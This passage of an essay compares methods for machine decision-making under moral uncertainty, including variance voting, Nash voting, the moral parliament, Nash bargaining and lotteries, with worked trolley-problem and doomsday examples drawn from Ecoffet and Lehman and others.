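1. For each theory i, the program estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total choiceworthiness to expect under that theory if the agent takes action *a* in situation s and follows the shared policy afterwards.
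2. It subtracts μᵢ(s), the average of these estimates over all the available actions.
3. It divides by σᵢ, a measure of how widely the theory's estimates typically spread. (σᵢ² is the variance across actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets.)
4. It multiplies each result by the theory's credence, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

It matters that the first step estimates each theory's values under the shared policy. In another gridworld, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but only after lying to the guard who protects him. Under deontology, the lie is slightly bad and the push is much worse. Under utilitarianism, the lie itself makes no difference. A standard method called Q-learning estimates each theory's values as if that theory would control every later choice. The utilitarian estimate for lying therefore assumed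 that the agent would go on to push the man, but the combined scores then ruled out the push. As a result, the agent often lied but didn't push, which saves nobody and is worse than doing nothing by deontology's standard. When Ecoffet and Lehman based the estimates on what the agent would actually do next, this behaviour disappeared.

Subtracting the average in the second step doesn't change which action ranks first, so the rule maximizes Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ, with wᵢ = Cᵢ/σᵢ. If the σᵢ stay fixed, this is the same as training on a reward of Σᵢ wᵢWᵢ. Despite its name, variance voting is a weighted sum like MEC, with exchange rates taken from the spread of each theory's values. Multiplying deontology's values by ten also multiplies its σ by ten, so the change cancels out, and Ecoffet and Lehman's agents behaved the same with either version of deontology.

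Variance voting also hedges. In one experiment, the agent can push a man onto the track (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert the trolley into two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). When X is ten, neither theory ranks diverting first. But if we treat this as the only situation the agent faces, variance voting selects diverting whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agent also chose this compromise when the credences were fairly close.

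### An option that nobody chooses

A further experiment adds a "doomsday" action to the original trolley problem, which harms a large number of people.

| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Doomsday is the worst option under both theories, and the agent never chose it. But adding this option led the agent to do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

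The arithmetic is simplest if X = 10 is again the only situation. Without doomsday, σ is 4.5 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so one unit of deontological value counts as much as nine units of utilitarian value. The theories then have equal and opposite scores, so the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding doomsday raises σ to about 139 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. One deontological unit then counts as much as about 31 utilitarian units, and the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 77% to divert. If doomsday's utilitarian value were −30,000, it would need more than 99%. The more people the agent could harm with the third option, the less the ten people on the track count in its choice between the other two.

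Ecoffet and Lehman consider deleting any option that is worst under every theory before calculating the spreads. This would work here, but giving even a tiny credence to a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the option back. They also suggest counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave this for later work.

If normalizing by variance discovered how much one theory's unit is worth in terms of another's, the answer shouldn't depend on whether there is a doomsday button in the room. The rate also depends on the agent's own behaviour, because σᵢ averages over the situations it meets. In one artificial example, Ecoffet and Lehman give two theories equal credence and opposite preferences about a first move. Whichever move the policy makes leads to a situation that lowers the spread of the theory opposed to that move. That theory's preference then gets more weight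 and reverses the policy, after which the same thing happens in the other direction. Training never settles, and neither does the exchange rate. (The rates did settle in their main experiments.)

Averaging over situations has an advantage over setting a new rate for every choice. Ted Lockhart proposed setting the rate in each decision so that the best and worst available options are equally far apart under every theory. Tarsney reports Andrew Sepielli's objection that the rate then changes from one choice to the next, so the rule can require a course of action that every theory ranks below an available alternative. A rate based on all conceivable options would be even more stable, but most consequentialist theories set no upper or lower limit on value, so there is no range to equalize. A variance over unlimited options would depend on how likely the designer took each option to be.

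Variance voting, then, seems to stipulate a comparison. Ecoffet and Lehman can accept this, since they assume that some theories are fundamentally incomparable and defend the method by appeal to proportional say. But there is no obvious reason to treat theories as equals, as that principle does. Voters can fairly complain if their ballots count for less because of the units used to record them, but nobody is wronged when a false theory has little influence. Proportional say is easier to defend when the credences stand for shares of a population, as they do in *Accounting for Context*, because the people in that population can ask for equal treatment.

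### Scores from language models, and reasons without sums

A designer today could skip the gridworld and ask a language model to rate each option from 0 to 10 under several ethical theories, then average the ratings by credence. This is Lockhart's proposal in another form, even though the shared range looks like a common scale. Suppose the model gives the worst available option 0 and the best 10. In the trolley case with ten people, diverting and doing nothing are 10 points apart under each theory. Once doomsday is also an option, they are 0.3 points apart under utilitarianism and 1 point apart under deontology. The credence in utilitarianism needed to divert rises from 50% to about 77%, much as it does under variance voting. Telling the model to use the same standard for every decision would avoid this shift, but someone would then have to explain how a 7 under one theory compares with a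 7 under another.

Letting a machine refine its values before it acts doesn't remove the need for a scale either. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend decision theory to agents, including artificial ones, that are uncertain about their own values. They prove that under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has positive expected utility. An agent that used this result to choose between rival moral theories would first need a utility scale that covered all the values it might come to hold.

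Other designers do not add up the theories' values. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that putting ethics into a numerical reward already tends to favour consequentialism, since it judges actions by the value of their outcomes. Her agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the water or come across someone drowning. It learns rules that link facts to obligations, such as a duty to rescue when someone is in the water, and learns which obligations take priority when it cannot meet them all. A "moral judge", who might represent the people affected by the system, corrects the agent when it overlooks a reason.

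An agent that follows a priority order needs no exchange rate, because the rule with priority wins. But the order doesn't by itself determine how to compare a small risk of pushing someone off the bridge with a good chance of saving someone else. Dargasz discusses the possible objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. She suggests that future versions might use expected outcomes to set priorities among reasons, which would again require measuring how much is at stake on each side.

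## Machines that vote, bargain or draw lots

A designer who can't defend an exchange rate between moral theories might treat them as parties to a political decision instead of adding up their values. Bostrom suggested this in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops his moral parliament in more detail.

In a parliament of 100, each percentage point of credence gives a theory one delegate. Before a vote, the delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. Each then votes for one option, believing that a lottery will decide and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives delegates a reason to bargain with even a small party, since they believe each of its votes for an option they hate makes that option more likely to win. In fact, the option with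 the most votes wins, so the agent never has to act on an option that almost nobody supported. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates don't know this rule, because the delegates are imaginary.

For example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view that counts pigs but not clams and favours the linguine, 10% in a view that counts all animals and favours the curry, and 20% in a view that simply forbids pork. Her most probable theory recommends the pie, but the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the rules don't guarantee this, because the pie would still have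 the most votes if the ten delegates who count all animals won over only the twenty who oppose pork.

Newberry and Ord present the parliament as a family of methods because they leave the voting rule and the agenda open. Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool in which delegates divide a budget among charitable projects. The delegates represent worldviews, which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories. The user sets the credences in these worldviews and chooses among several procedures.

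### Does a vote escape the objection?

Nissan-Rozen's objection about exchange rates between theories doesn't seem to apply here, because each delegate needs to know only how the options rate under one theory. The sizes of values can still matter, since a delegate may concede an issue that is minor by that theory's standards in return for support on a major one. This trade compares two amounts of value within the same theory, which a vNM scale allows.

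Bob's case also causes little trouble at first. Both of his theories rank the safe act *c* above the risky act *l*, so his delegates choose *c* unanimously. Once he knows the state, one theory ranks *l* higher and the other ranks *c* higher, so the vote is tied. A tie isn't a preference for *l*, and if the parliament keeps its earlier decision in a tie, Bob never predictably reverses his choice. If his credences were 51% and 49%, the larger delegation would win every vote, and Bob would be consistent only because he was following a single theory.

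A majority vote among three theories can be inconsistent even if none of them is risk-averse. In the earlier example, one theory assigned −10 in each state, but a loss of 3 is enough to make the vote inconsistent. Suppose again that the theories are equally credible and the three states are equally likely. The table gives the value of *l* minus the value of *c*.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
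|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Theory 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1/3 |

The delegates all choose *c* if they vote before they know the state, but *l* wins by two to one if they vote afterwards, because a majority vote doesn't reflect how much the minority loses.

The designer therefore has to decide whether the machine votes before or after it learns the facts. If *l* and *c* are the only options, voting early and sticking to the result seems better, since every theory expects to gain from it. But a machine that can plan ahead could also choose *l* in some states and *c* in others, and the majority preferences then run in a circle. Two of the three theories prefer "*l* in state 1 only" to "always *c*". A different pair prefers "*l* in states 1 and 2" to "*l* in state 1 only", and another pair prefers "always *l*" to "*l* in states 1 and 2".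 Yet all three prefer "always *c*" to "always *l*", so the result depends on the order of the votes.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that majority preferences can form a cycle, and regard this as a major theoretical defect. They also describe a dilemma about how much the parliament should decide at once. If it votes on one narrow question at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. If it settled every choice in a lifetime at once, it would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

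### Bargaining without a common scale

Newberry and Ord leave the negotiations to the imagination. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace them with a formula adapted from the mathematician John Nash. The agent picks the option *a*, which may be a lottery, with the largest value of

(u₁(*a*) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(*a*) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ is the option's vNM value under theory i, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the theory's value for the "disagreement point", the result if the parties fail to agree. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, so the choice doesn't change.

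Suppose three options have the values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst result, 0. The formula picks the middle option whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. If only the two extreme options are available, it picks a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a probability equal to the credence in that theory.

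This lottery brings back Bob's problem. Beforehand, *c* is better under both theories, so the formula selects it. Once Bob knows the state, the theories rank keeping *c* and switching to *l* differently. If the disagreement point again gives each theory its worst result, the formula selects a fair coin toss between the two. Bob knows in advance that he will toss the coin in either state, even though the toss is worse than *c* under both theories (about 0.52 against 0.55 under T1, and 0.55 against 0.6 under T2). Bargaining therefore avoids an exchange rate but loses the consistency that vNM values gave to MEC.

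In the three-theory case, bargaining does better than majority voting if the delegates can consider every plan in advance. If the disagreement point treats the theories alike, then by symmetry the delegates agree on "always *c*", which also has the highest total. But if they bargain only after learning the state, they give *l* a two-thirds chance, which every delegate would have rejected beforehand.

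Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar problem in a case with no uncertainty about facts. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more.

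| Values under utilitarianism and common sense | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, the agreement follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory, so she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. This gives a value of 9 under both theories. If she bargains over the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the average value is 0 under both theories. For a machine, the outcome would depend on how the programmer divided its choices into separate decisions.

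The programmer would also have to choose the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely natural choice. "Do nothing" is one candidate, but it could put a theory in a very weak bargaining position. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and the two theories rank two options in opposite order. Suppose also that, according to the less probable theory, the disagreement point is exactly as bad as the worse option. If, according to the more probable theory, the disagreement point is worse than the worse option by more than 99 times the difference between the two options, bargaining selects the 1% theory's preferred option with certainty.

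Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also question the kind of caution that the formula produces. A donor who is unsure whether to fund poverty relief or animal welfare may want to split the money. The formula can justify a split, but it justifies equally well a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause. They doubt that people who want to split would accept the coin toss. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of MEC is better than bargaining.

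### Votes on a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman tested a method called *Nash voting*, in which a separate learning program votes on behalf of each theory. Every program starts an episode with the same budget of votes. At each step, it votes for or against each available action, which uses up part of its budget. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against one another, with the aim of reaching a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better for its theory by changing its strategy alone.

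The credences scale the votes rather than the budgets so that a theory doesn't gain voting power when the designer splits it into variants. Suppose credences set the budgets instead, with 0.4 for deontology and 0.6 for utilitarianism, and a vote's size is the square root of the budget spent on it. Deontology can then cast a vote of about 0.63, and utilitarianism wins with 0.77. But if the designer splits deontology into two variants with 0.2 each, their votes can total 0.89, and deontology wins.

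In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track, because each program spent its whole budget of votes on the only decision. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode, without renewing the budget or revealing how many people the second would endanger. The agent now saved some of its votes when the stakes in the first problem were low, so its choice there depended partly on how many people were at risk.

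In the double trolley problem, variance voting sometimes chose the compromise of diverting the trolley into two people, but Nash voting never did, apart from minor artefacts. The program whose theory had more credence had learned its opponent's preferences, so it could vote just heavily enough to get its favourite option. In another version, Ecoffet and Lehman randomly assigned each program a theory during training, so that neither could learn which theory it was voting against. The possible theories included an artificial "altered deontology" that treats diverting as worse than pushing. When the researchers tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent occasionally chose the compromise.

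Both repairs work by withholding information, much as Newberry and Ord do when they let delegates believe in a lottery. The evidence for them is fairly limited, though, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once and many of the Nash voting runs were unstable. When they combined the double trolley problem with repeated decisions, training never stabilized, and they couldn't tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

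Nash voting has one advantage over variance voting, since adding the doomsday option didn't change its choices. But Ecoffet and Lehman prove that it turns into variance voting, and so into a weighted sum, if the programs must cast votes that match their theories' values up to a change of scale instead of voting tactically. The proof assumes a fixed sequence of situations and that each vote uses up voting budget in proportion to its square.

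In the three-theory case, a single Nash vote held after the facts are known chooses *l* by two to one, as an ordinary vote does. The result could be better if each program had one voting budget for a long series of such choices. If each divided its votes in proportion to what was at stake for its theory, the program facing a loss of 3 would outvote the two that each stood to gain 1, and the agent would keep *c*. But Ecoffet and Lehman's results suggest that it may be hard to train the programs to budget their votes well.

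### Nissan-Rozen's lotteries

Nissan-Rozen proposed a different method before he wrote against hedging. In *Doing the best one can* (2012), he argues that when agents can't assign exact moral values without being arbitrary, a lottery is sometimes the only rational choice. His doctoral thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (2011), gives a detailed version of the argument. It uses degrees of belief in comparisons, such as "giving the kidney to P is better than giving it to Q", not amounts of value. Its rule is that an agent should never choose an act if another available option is more likely than not to be better.

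Sometimes every act breaks this rule. Suppose a doctor with one kidney to give is 60% confident that P should get it rather than Q, 70% confident in Q over R, and 80% confident in R over P. Whoever the doctor chooses, someone else is probably a better choice. Nissan-Rozen shows that if lotteries are allowed, at least one option always satisfies the rule. In his proof, the agent plays a game against itself, in which the payoff for picking an act is the agent's degree of belief that it is better than the act the other player picks. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and that strategy is a lottery that satisfies the rule.

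When three options form a circle, each gets a weight of 2q − 1, where q is the degree of belief in the comparison between the other two. P's weight is therefore 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, Q's is 0.6 and R's is 0.2, which gives them chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The reasoning for P's weight is that only R ranks above P, so P's chance should grow with the doctor's confidence that Q should come before R.

Nissan-Rozen recommends a lottery only as a last resort, if the circle remains after agents have reconsidered their judgements. In 2011 he still told them to maximize expected moral value whenever they could compare degrees of value across the competing moral claims.

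The thesis compares acts with uncertain results by averaging the degrees of belief over the states in which the results differ. In the three-theory case, the agent's confidence that *l* is better is two-thirds in every state, if we take that confidence to be its total credence in the theories that rank *l* higher in that state. The average is also two-thirds, so the agent chooses *l* before learning the state and does not reverse its choice afterwards. But before the state is known, all three theories rank *l* lower, so choosing it violates moral dominance, which Nissan-Rozen chose to keep in his later paper.

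Ignoring amounts can lead to bad choices even without moral uncertainty. In one example from the thesis, an agent is certain that fewer deaths are better and must choose among three acts. The table shows the number of deaths in each state.

| | Probability 4/9 | Probability 3/9 | Probability 2/9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Act 2 | 100 | 400 | 400 | about 267 |
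| Act 3 | 200 | 100 | 400 | about 211 |

Act 1 probably leads to fewer deaths than act 2. When the results differ, act 2 is more likely to be better than act 3, and act 3 is more likely to be better than act 1. Nissan-Rozen's rule gives each act a one-third chance, which leads to about 226 deaths on average, while act 1 would limit deaths to 200. An agent with no access to amounts of value couldn't object to this, but a machine that can count deaths has a good reason not to use the rule here.

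### Picking a theory at random

A simpler lottery picks a theory at random, with a chance equal to its credence, and does what that theory recommends. Ecoffet and Lehman object that it can never choose a compromise. Suppose three options have values of 0, 99 and 100 under one theory and 100, 99 and 0 under another. The lottery never picks the middle option, although it is nearly the best under both theories. Nissan-Rozen's rule is no better in this respect, because it also ignores the sizes of the differences. With 60% credence in one of the theories, it always picks the option that theory ranks highest.

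Their other objection is more serious for a machine that acts many times. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever, and the machine can do it. If the machine draws a new theory at every step, it has about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps. Nissan-Rozen's rule gives the shutdown no chance, provided that every alternative is more likely than not to be better.

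Drawing a theory once, before deployment, would greatly reduce the danger. It would also prevent Bob's predictable reversals, because the machine would follow the same theory before and after it learned the facts. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that many teams might deploy agents, each with its own draw, and that a team would have to draw again whenever it revised its credences.
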